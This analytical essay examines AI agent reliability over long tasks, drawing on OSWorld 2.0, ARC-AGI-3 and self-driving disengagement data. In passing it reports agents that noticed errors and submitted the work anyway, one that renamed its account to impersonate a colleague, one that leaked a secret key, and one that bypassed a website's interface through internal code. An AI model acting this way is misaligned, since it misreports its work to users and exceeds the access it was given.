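On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it took one action per step, and it used about 318 steps per task. If every step carried the same risk, the failure rate would be 1 − 0.139^(1/318), or about 0.6% per step. Leading agents complete 79 to 83% of the original OSWorld's tasks in about 30 steps, which implies a failure rate of 0.6 to 0.8% per step. Equal reliability per step on both benchmarks would therefore produce roughly the large difference in scores.

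A constant failure rate per minute of human time fits the results much less well. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take people 48 times as long as the original tasks, so under this model an agent that completes 83% of the original tasks would complete almost none of the new ones (0.83⁴⁸ is about 0.01%). A constant failure rate per step fits the results because the new tasks take only about 11 times as many steps.

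The same calculation for the other single-action runs in *OSWORLD 2.0* shows its limits:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Implied failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 190.5 | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 318.4 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 253.3 | 1.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 326.7 | 0.9% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 179.3 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 173.5 | 2.0% |

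Claude Opus 4.8 completes more tasks than Opus 4.7 but appears less reliable per step, because it needs far fewer steps. MiniMax M3 has the same implied failure rate per step as Opus 4.8 but completes only a quarter as many tasks. The rate also depends on what counts as a step. When Opus 4.8 could batch its actions, it completed 20.6% of tasks with about 482 actions in 103 turns, which implies a failure rate of 0.3% per action or 1.5% per turn.

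These rates are only illustrations, because real steps are not independent. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 77.67% on OSWorld 2.0, where tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. If it met each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would complete about 0.1% of tasks. It completed 44.33%, because its failures are concentrated in some of the tasks.

Errors can also cluster on a few hard steps, as *LEAD* (2026) found for long puzzles and algorithmic problems. If an agent never failed 315 steps of a 318-step task but had a 52% chance of succeeding at each of the other three, it would complete 14% of such tasks. A risk of about 0.6% at every step would give the same completion rate, but the agent could improve much faster by mastering the three hard steps than by becoming slightly more reliable at every step.

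### Steps per human minute

Fields differ in how many steps an agent needs for a minute of human work. If r is the number of steps per human minute and e is the small chance of a fatal error at each step, the 50% horizon in minutes is roughly

h = 0.69 / (r × e)

Halving the number of steps per minute therefore lengthens the horizon as much as halving the error rate. This table shows the horizons that would result if every agent failed at 0.6% of its steps:

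| Work | Steps per human minute | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Original OSWorld | 15 | 8 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 35 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 1.6 | 74 minutes |
| Imaginary coding agent with one command every five minutes | 0.2 | 9 hours 36 minutes |

The first three rows are rough because they divide average step counts by median human times. The coding agent's pace is an assumption, but a plausible one. An agent can rename a function throughout a large program with one command, while a person may need several minutes to find and change every use. On a screen, even a simple form requires a separate action for most fields.

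Most original OSWorld tasks consist of such small actions, which is why they need so many steps per minute. In OSWorld 2.0, people spend more of their time reading documents and comparing records, and an agent can take in a page from one or two screenshots. This may explain why agents' horizons look longer on OSWorld 2.0 when we convert scores to horizons by assuming a constant hazard. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon is 8 minutes on the original benchmark and 42 minutes on the new one.

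Taking fewer steps does not help if each step becomes riskier. For example, a single command that edits a whole spreadsheet can replace many clicks, but a mistake in it can damage many cells. GPT-5.5, which worked mostly through code, made about 150 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task, and its 13% completion rate implies a failure rate of 1.4% per call. At that rate, its horizon is 33 minutes instead of 74, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.7's.

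To match software's 16-hour horizon at 15 steps per minute, an agent would have to complete 14,400 steps without failing in half of its attempts. That requires a failure rate of about 0.005% per step, less than a hundredth of the present rate. At 3.3 steps per minute, a failure rate of about 0.02% per step would be enough.

### Fields with stricter requirements

Strict reliability standards affect which tasks people delegate, but they did not create the measured gap, because benchmarks in mathematics, software and computer use are usually compared at the same 50% success rate. Suppose a programmer accepts an 80% success rate because tests catch most bad code, while an accountant demands 99% for payments. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the programmer's requirement divides the 50% horizon by 3 and the accountant's divides it by 69. The ratio of the programmer's useful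 horizon to the accountant's would then be 22 times the ratio of their 50% horizons.

Claude Opus 5's 74-minute horizon in computer use would shrink to 24 minutes at 80% reliability, about one minute at 99% and six seconds at 99.9%. Six seconds is enough for one click, at one action every four seconds. These figures come from the most optimistic of the three curves. Carmakers have to meet standards far stricter than 99.9%, because a single error can kill someone.

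Benchmarks also differ in how strictly they define success. In contest mathematics only the final answer counts, whereas an agent fails an OSWorld 2.0 task if it misses a single checkpoint, even a small one such as a file name. If checkpoints were independent, an agent would have to meet 94% of them to complete 20.6% of the tasks. Because failures cluster, the rule's real effect is smaller, but its size is unknown.

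### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Errors would accumulate faster than the simple formula predicts if each mistake made the next one more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that was long but required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

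All but the two smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, about half of its runs would have reached 69 turns without a mistake, so the models became less accurate as the task went on.

The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more errors when their history contained more errors. With a clean history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not their main problem, but they also became less accurate when the history contained errors. A language model is trained to continue text with what is most likely to come next, and a history full of wrong answers makes another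 wrong answer more likely.

Reasoning models did not have this weakness. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to seek the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or that the models may ignore their old answers, since their written reasoning did not refer back to them. Nearly all leading agents now reason this way, so the effect is probably smaller for them than the first experiments suggest.

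Reasoning also lengthened the chains of steps that models could complete in one turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies a failure rate of about 0.01% per step, about 60 times lower than the rate in OSWorld. If a person needed five seconds per step, the 2,176 steps would take about three hours. GPT-5 would then have a horizon of hours despite taking nearly as many steps per human minute as models do in the original OSWorld, which is a rare combination. The steps are much easier than office work, but the result shows how reliable a model can be when it works entirely in text and can recheck a sum before answering.

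*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated the kinds of error in a similar experiment. A small model, Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, processed 400 records one by one. It had to number them, add two figures in each and recognise records it had seen before. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. But its error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some records then repeated ones from much further back.

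Adding irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval added 10 to one of the model's counts. The model carried the wrong number forward in all 20 runs, but when each message began with the correct count, it returned to the right number within two steps. A computer-use agent also has to carry totals and conditions past a lot of irrelevant material. The experiment suggests that it may do better to save them in a file and reread them than to rely on its last message. However, the model tested was small and didn't use reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the best agents.

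Newer models still lose accuracy over long sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested them on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. The decline was much smaller when the model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, possibly because a coding agent can run its program and repair what fails.

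### Recovery

An error is fatal only if the agent does not correct it in time. If an agent makes errors at a rate e and corrects a share c of them, its rate of fatal errors is e × (1 − c). An agent that corrects nine out of ten errors therefore has a horizon ten times as long as one that makes errors at the same rate and corrects none.

The fields differ greatly in how easily an agent can undo a mistake. A model can rewrite a wrong line in a proof, and version control can restore the old code when a change fails its tests, but a sent message or a submitted form is usually final. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project containing a secret access key to the code-sharing site GitLab. The owner can cancel such a key, but deleting the file does not remove any copies that others have made.

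People seem to recover from mistakes better than AI agents do. Ord notes that METR's human testers completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that take around 12 hours. If their chance of failing had been the same in every minute of work, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. The testers may have done better because they corrected their mistakes, but it may also be that the stronger testers accounted for most of the successes on long tasks.

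Agents on OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their action budget on recovery and repair. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, and GPT-5.5 spent about 3% on each. XLANG Lab also found that agents sometimes noticed an error and submitted the work anyway, so the small share may not simply mean that they made few mistakes or fixed them quickly. One agent repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

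Better models may not correct a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its mistakes. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its mistakes, perhaps because those that remained were harder to find. It still had fewer errors left at the end, on about 5% of questions compared with 25% for GPT-3.5. All of this evidence comes from older models.

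*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering research questions. The error that led to failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. No attempt at repair removed the original error. The study included only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover. An AI model annotated the runs.

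In one example from the same study, an agent needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back. Software that returns agents to an earlier point can also make them repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

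Restoring the agent's own state to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error came from a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. An undo button would therefore be of limited help to computer-use agents unless they also learned to recognise what had gone wrong.

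## What do hidden and changing environments add to the difficulty?

Scattered and unstated facts probably make long office tasks harder for agents, though the evidence is mostly qualitative. Facts that change while the agent works can explain only a small part of the measured gap, because few benchmark tasks contain them.

The counting problem about multiples of 3 and 5 states everything a solver needs and does not change while the solver works. In OSWorld 2.0's expense claim task, the agent must gather information from several places, and a new e-mail can change what it should claim while it works. The account codes are in a guideline, the amounts are in e-mails and bank records, and the employee's cost centre is only in an earlier claim. In a run that *OSWORLD 2.0* traces, the agent read the account codes at step 9, opened the earlier claim at step 139 and began a new form at step 290.

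A task is partially observable when what the agent sees at a given moment is not enough to choose the best action. In poker, for example, players cannot see each other's cards. On a computer, the same form may need different entries depending on whether a manager has changed a rule in a chat window hidden behind it. The agent has to look for the missing facts, remember them, and notice when they are out of date.

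Software work is partially observable too, so hidden facts alone cannot explain why computer use is so far behind it. The effort needed to find those facts may matter more. One search command can list every mention of a function in thousands of files, and the files usually stay the same until the agent edits them. An agent that works through the screen may have to open several programs and take a screenshot of each to find one cost centre.

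### Ten sources of difficulty

XLANG Lab tagged the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 with ten "challenge phenomena". A task can have several tags. The table shows how many tasks have each tag and what share of those tasks each of two agents completed.

| Source of difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several sources | 46 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Visual or spatial precision | 45 | 13.3% | 11.1% |
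| Inferring unstated facts | 43 | 18.6% | 14.0% |
| Tracking many items | 43 | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 15.4% | 20.5% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| New information during the task | 10 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| A screen that changes between looking and acting | 6 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Asking the user for missing information | 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
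| All tasks | 108 | 13.9% | 13.0% |

An agent may fail a task before it reaches the tagged difficulty, so a low score does not prove that the difficulty caused the failures. XLANG Lab therefore examined the runs of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and labelled each run separately for every tag on its task. "Handled" means the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it. "Blocked" means it reached the difficulty and failed because of it. "Untested" covers runs that never reached the difficulty, failed for another reason or took a shortcut around it.

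GPT-5.5 completed one task by comparing a schedule from e-mail attachments with a calendar and removing only the personal events that clashed. MiniMax M3 failed another task because it delivered only one of the CVs it should have collected, although it had found the right applicants.

*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that all current agents are weak at inferring unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicts and keeping up with changes. It says agents score lowest in these areas, but the completion rates of the two strongest agents in the analysis do not show this. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 8 of the 43 tasks with unstated facts and only 7 of the other 65. GPT-5.5 completed 8 of the 39 tasks with conflicting information and only 6 of the other 69. Partial scores do not show a clear weakness either. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 45.1% and 52.5% on the four groups, close to its average of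 49.1%, and did worse on tutorials and visual work.

These comparisons cannot rule out a weakness, because the tasks differ in other ways. Many of the tasks without hidden facts involve technical drawings or video, which are hard for different reasons. But with only these comparisons, the conclusion still depends on how XLANG Lab interpreted the runs. A cleaner experiment would be to give agents the same tasks with and without the hidden facts in the instructions.

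The labelled runs also come from older models. Mengqi Yuan, a lead author of *OSWORLD 2.0*, said in a September 2026 talk that Claude Fable 5.1 had completed more than 45% of the tasks, about the same share as Claude Opus 5's best leaderboard entry. These newer runs have no labels, so it is unclear whether hidden facts still block agents as often.

### A purchase order overtaken by new messages

In one task, the agent helps an accountant fill in a purchase order form. A manager, Sarah, has posted budget limits and approved suppliers in a team chat, and colleagues have sent their requests. While the agent is reading one request, Sarah reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. Later she corrects two errors in her instructions, raising the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and naming a different approved supplier.

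Each message can make finished lines of the form wrong, as if somebody had changed the counting problem from "1 to 100" to "1 to 200" after the solver had counted the multiples of 3. To correct the form, the agent has to notice the message, work out which earlier decisions depended on the old rule, and redo them.

Claude Opus 4.7 missed an approval for Salesforce, a customer-management program. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, recorded requests it should have left out, and altered a protected row. GPT-5.5 also overwrote the protected row, an error it could have made even if the rules had never changed. So although XLANG Lab designed this task around new messages, they were only one cause of failure.

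An agent could also catch most late changes by checking the chat again just before submitting the form, but only if it remembered which entries the old rules had affected. Yuan attributed many simple errors to this kind of forgetting. An agent may read a number near the beginning and no longer have it by step 300.

### The moving pop-up

Another task asks the agent to select a suite at a Paris hotel on a travel website. An advertisement covers part of the page and keeps moving. The agent correctly locates the "Close" button in each screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. Yuan compared such agents to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them to act.

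A computer-use agent has very little time to click a moving target after taking a screenshot. Suppose a button 20 pixels wide moves sideways at 50 pixels a second. A click aimed at the button's centre in the screenshot hits it only if the click comes within 0.2 seconds. After 10 seconds, the button has moved 500 pixels.

XLANG Lab describes some tasks of this kind as structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 received full marks for the task by reading the website's code, finding the internal functions for choosing a room, and calling them directly instead of using the page's buttons.

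GPT-5.5 also passed a browser game in which a dinosaur has to jump over obstacles, by writing a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. These workarounds help explain how it completed three of the six tasks with changing screens. An agent can sometimes hand quick reactions over to a program, but such successes are little evidence of how well the agent copes with delay on its own. XLANG Lab also warns that bypassing the visible interface can create security risks.

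### Where the delay comes from

The most detailed measurements of delay are in *OSWorld-Human*, by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025). They timed Agent S2, running on GPT-4.1, on 37 tasks from the original OSWorld. Calling the model to plan the next step and reflect on the last one took 75 to 94% of the time, depending on the program. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took only a few per cent.

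In one task, the agent took 50 steps and just over 40 minutes to set up a restricted user account, or about 48 seconds per step. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took it 12 minutes, although a person should need less than 30 seconds. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model its whole history at every step. Giving the agent a text description of the screen often slowed it further, since producing the description took 3 to 26 seconds.

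Newer agents are faster overall. GPT-6 Astra takes 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, less than half the time a person typically needs. But if it took as many turns as Claude Opus 4.8 did when batching its actions, each turn would last about 23 seconds, which is far too long to follow a moving object.

Batching actions saves time but makes the agent act on older information. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4.7 actions per turn. If a message arrives after the first action, the agent may finish the rest of the batch before seeing it.

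A task horizon counts human working time, so delay doesn't directly affect it when the environment waits for the agent. In OSWorld 2.0, delay matters mainly in the few tasks where something changes on its own.

### How much live change can explain

Claude Opus 4.7 failed seven of the ten tasks with new information and four of the six with changing screens. Even if live change caused all 11 failures, they were only 12% of the 93 tasks it failed. Completing those 11 tasks would have raised its score from 13.9% to 24.1%. Assuming a slope of 0.6, its horizon would have been 2.2 times as long, whereas horizons in software are about 50 times as long as in computer use.

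The groups are also too small to show how much harder a task becomes when its environment changes during the work. A score of 3 out of 10, for example, has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did seem to do worse on these tasks, with a partial score of 22.0% on those with new information and 4.7% on those with changing screens, compared with 41.5% overall. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no comparable drop.

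The original OSWorld has none of these mid-task messages, and according to Yuan its instructions always named the program to use. Its tasks are short and involve few programs. Yet the gap was already about as large in 2025, when computer-use horizons were measured on such tasks, so neither live changes nor facts scattered across many records can have caused most of that gap. They may matter more in real offices, where colleagues send messages all day, but OSWorld 2.0's mix of tasks cannot show how often they do.

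### ARC-AGI-3

A set of unfamiliar puzzle games can test the effect of hidden information separately, with little need for vision or speed. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Most games take people only a few minutes.

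Nothing changes between the player's actions, so a model loses nothing by thinking slowly. The models receive each grid as text. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so it is not a success rate and can't be converted into a task horizon.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50% on games that people learn in minutes, even though models could already do software tasks that take people many hours. Hidden rules were apparently enough to cause this large gap, since the games posed no difficulty in seeing or clicking. But the gap shrank quickly. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same set-up.

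Part of the earlier weakness came from the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Since each grid has 4,096 cells, the history could hold at most about 40 grids.

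OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups on games that are not public. In the standard one, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves its private reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

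| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made a large difference in the standard set-up and almost none with the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions must think more to recover them. On games Astra solved in both set-ups, it was also 3.66 times as fast with the Provider Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes).

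In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Some of the gain must come from something else, perhaps the summaries or the way the software presents past moves. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the standard set-up both removes their memory and puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

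Astra's notes show more directly how it kept track of a game. It used its own shorthand to record object positions, rules, unfinished plans and, in one game, the turn number and the direction the player was facing. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once it had a working model of the game, it rarely needed to experiment.

Other developers report that Claude Opus 5 improves in the same way. It scored 30.2% in the standard set-up. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for running agents, claims that the model scored 99.95% with the team's own software. Nobody has independently confirmed that figure, and such software may give the model tools as well as memory.

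Training on similar games might explain why Astra scored 62.7% when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Both used the standard set-up, so better memory does not explain the gap. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' models had learned from large numbers of tasks resembling its two earlier benchmarks. One sign was that Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours although the prompt never explained the code. New games would also suit reinforcement learning, since they are quick to run and easy to check. It is unknown whether models were trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

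It is also uncertain how far the gains carry over to office work. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. An agent in OSWorld 2.0 has to remember facts from several programs, and some of those facts may become outdated. Still, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rank in the same order on both benchmarks, scoring 0.4%, 7.8% and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and completing 13.0%, 27.3% and 44.3% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks. The higher-scoring models could be better at tracking hidden information, or just better overall. Running the same model on OSWorld 2.0 with and without retained reasoning would help to separate these explanations.

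## Why has driving improved so much more slowly?

Driving improved slowly until 2025, but METR's doubling time of about 20 months no longer describes it well. In volunteers' records of Tesla's driving system, the distance between serious errors grew about fivefold from May 2025 to June 2026, mostly in one jump with a new version. Whether driving is behind mathematics and software depends largely on which errors count as failures.

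### From miles to a horizon

METR used data on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes by itself but needs an attentive person at the wheel. Tesla does not publish how often drivers take over, so volunteers record problems and upload them to a public website, the FSD Community Tracker (Fortune, 2025). METR took the average distance between disengagements for each version, dropped versions with few city or highway miles, and weighted the two kinds of road equally.

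Suppose a version averages 100 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on the highway. At METR's assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway, those halves take 100 and 50 minutes, so the average time between disengagements is 2.5 hours. If the risk of failure is constant, the 50% horizon is ln 2 times that, or about 1.7 hours, and the 99% horizon is about 1.5 minutes.

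The assumed speeds matter little. If city traffic moved at 20 miles an hour, the horizon would be a third longer, but the doubling time would stay the same.

METR found that the task horizon for driving doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. In 20 months, software's horizon would double five times at four months per doubling, or about five and a half times at the 3.6 months that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives for METR's latest results. If the two fields started level, software's horizon would then be 16 to 24 times as long as driving's. But this assumes that driving kept to its old trend, and newer tracker data suggest that it did not.

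### The jump with version 14

In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted the tracker's records up to June 2026. In the tracker, a disengagement is critical if the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. The horizons below use METR's speeds, which average 40 miles an hour over equal distances of city and highway.

| FSD version | Date | Miles per critical disengagement | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
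|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | early 2022 | 128 | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes |
| 13.2.9 | May 2025 | 395 | 6.8 hours | 6 minutes |
| 14.2.2.5 | late 2025 | 1,051 | 18 hours | 16 minutes |
| All of version 14 | June 2026 | 1,950 | 34 hours | 29 minutes |

Roth fits a doubling time of just under a year to these and two other versions. The fit dates version 13.2.9 to mid-2024, but Fortune reports that Tesla released it in May 2025. With the later date, the horizon doubled about every two years until May 2025 and then every five to six months, almost as fast as in software.

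One new version accounts for most of this speed-up, so it is too early to call it a trend. In Roth's monthly data, which cover all the versions in use, the share of drives with at least one critical disengagement fell from 6.1% in May 2025 to 0.8% in December, but was back up to 1.8% in May 2026. These figures look more like a single large improvement than steady progress.

The first version 14 builds also show that early data can mislead. Version 14.1 averaged more than 9,000 miles between critical disengagements, but only a small group of early users had it. When Tesla offered version 14.2 as a free trial to about 1.5 million cars, the average fell to about 1,600 miles. Roth attributes the drop to the unreliable first number rather than to worse software. Including version 14.1 raises the average for all of version 14 only slightly, since version 14.3 alone reached 1,750 miles.

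### Which takeovers count as failures?

Drivers also take over for reasons other than safety. The tracker's examples of non-critical disengagements are being in the wrong lane, courtesy to other drivers and trouble merging. METR refers only to "disengagements", so it may have counted these too.

The choice makes an enormous difference. On version 14.3, 99% of drives had no critical disengagement, but only 64.5% had no disengagement at all. One critical disengagement per 1,750 miles on 1% of drives implies that a typical drive is about 17 miles long. If takeovers happen at random, 64.5% of drives without one means an average of 0.44 per drive, or one every 40 miles. The same calculation for earlier versions gives this table:

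| FSD version | Drives without a critical takeover | Drives without any takeover | 50% horizon, critical only | 50% horizon, any takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 93.2% | 74.0% | 4.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 13.2 | 96.5% | 80.2% | 7.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 14.2 | 98.9% | 83.1% | 28 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 14.3 | 99.0% | 64.5% | 30 hours | 42 minutes |

The horizon grew more than sixfold from version 12.5 to version 14.3 when only critical takeovers are counted, but shrank when all takeovers are counted. Roth attributes the latest drop to build 14.3.2, which braked for no reason and made navigation errors, and sees signs of recovery in the next build. But even version 14.2's horizon was only about one and a half times as long as version 12.5's.

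METR's first draft put driving's time horizon close to those of mathematics and software in 2025. The 1.2 hours between takeovers of any kind on version 13.2 match that much better than the 7.7 hours between critical ones. So METR probably counted all takeovers, or the tracker's figures have changed since.

Some of the apparent gain in safety may come from a change in how drivers classify disengagements. In about 2,500 miles of early data on version 12.5.2, Electrek found a critical disengagement every 35 miles and a disengagement of any kind every 17, so about half were critical. On version 14.3, only about one in 44 disengagements was critical. The car probably makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but drivers who have come to trust it may also rate the same mistake as less serious.

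### Who drives, and where

Volunteers choose when to switch the driving system on, so the horizon will look too long if they avoid heavy rain and confusing junctions. They may also take over when the car would have coped, which makes the horizon look too short. METR acknowledged the first problem, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

Chance is a smaller problem, at least for versions with a lot of data. Electrek counted 40,000 recorded miles on version 13.2.9. Fortune gave a figure at the time of one critical disengagement per 340 miles, which implies about 118 disengagements. With that many, chance alone would cause an error of roughly 9%.

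Where people drive matters far more. In Roth's data, critical disengagements are 2,524 miles apart in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. The gap between Texas and Oregon is about 32-fold, twice as large as the whole improvement since 2022. Small samples may explain some of the gap, but if more volunteers in Texas joined the tracker, the national figure would rise without any change in the software.

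City driving is also harder than highway driving. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the tracker showed one critical intervention every 40 miles in cities, compared with one every 21 miles earlier. METR's equal weighting keeps a shift towards highways from looking like progress, but it cannot correct for easier cities or better weather.

To check whether new users had distorted the results, Roth excluded people with less than 50 miles. This changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point, which Roth considers negligible, and made no difference for versions 14.2 and 14.3. For version 14.1, though, 0.2% of experienced users' drives had a critical disengagement, compared with 0.6% of all users' drives, a threefold difference in risk.

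Comparing the same volunteers across versions is a better check, but only 17 of the 387 had usable data on both version 13 and version 14. Twelve of them did at least as well on version 14, and the average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points. Volunteers with no critical disengagements on version 14 are missing from this group, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

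### Waymo

The more basic objection to METR's estimate is that it uses Tesla, which is probably not the leader. METR's trend for software includes only models that beat all earlier ones. In driving, METR considered Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, far ahead, but used Tesla because Waymo does not publish the necessary data. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what the claim meant.

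By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five urban areas, 50 million more than three months earlier. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened.

Waymo calculated these figures itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which takes human crash rates from police reports and matches them to Waymo's road types, vehicle types and locations. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company also raises the human rate of injury crashes by 32% to account for unreported ones. The comparison covers only surface streets, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that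 it hardly ever snows where Waymo operates and that the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day.

An independent study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

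Tesla has begun to run robotaxis in Austin. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months under the same federal rule, which includes any contact with a person, vehicle or object. At 50 million miles a quarter, that is roughly one every 125,000 miles. Waymo therefore has about half as many crashes per mile as Tesla, though the comparison is rough because the cities differ and 14 crashes is a small sample.

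### Why crash rates do not give the same horizon

Waymo's crash rate of 1.28 per million miles works out to an average of about 780,000 miles between crashes. At 30 miles an hour, METR's formula would give a 50% horizon of about 18,000 hours, or two years of nonstop driving. That is more than 500 times Tesla's 34 hours, mostly because the two figures are based on different events.

Drivers usually take over before the car hits anything, and nobody knows how many of those situations would have ended in a crash. Roth notes that Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million supervised miles, and infers about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash. This ratio cannot show how often the car would crash without supervision, because the crash count excludes crashes that drivers prevented.

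Many of Waymo's crashes were also not caused by its software. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed the company's 45 most serious crashes over several months in 2025. Few were Waymo's fault, and in the one that most clearly was, a wheel had come off. A perfect driver would still be hit by others, so the crash rate can fall only so far.

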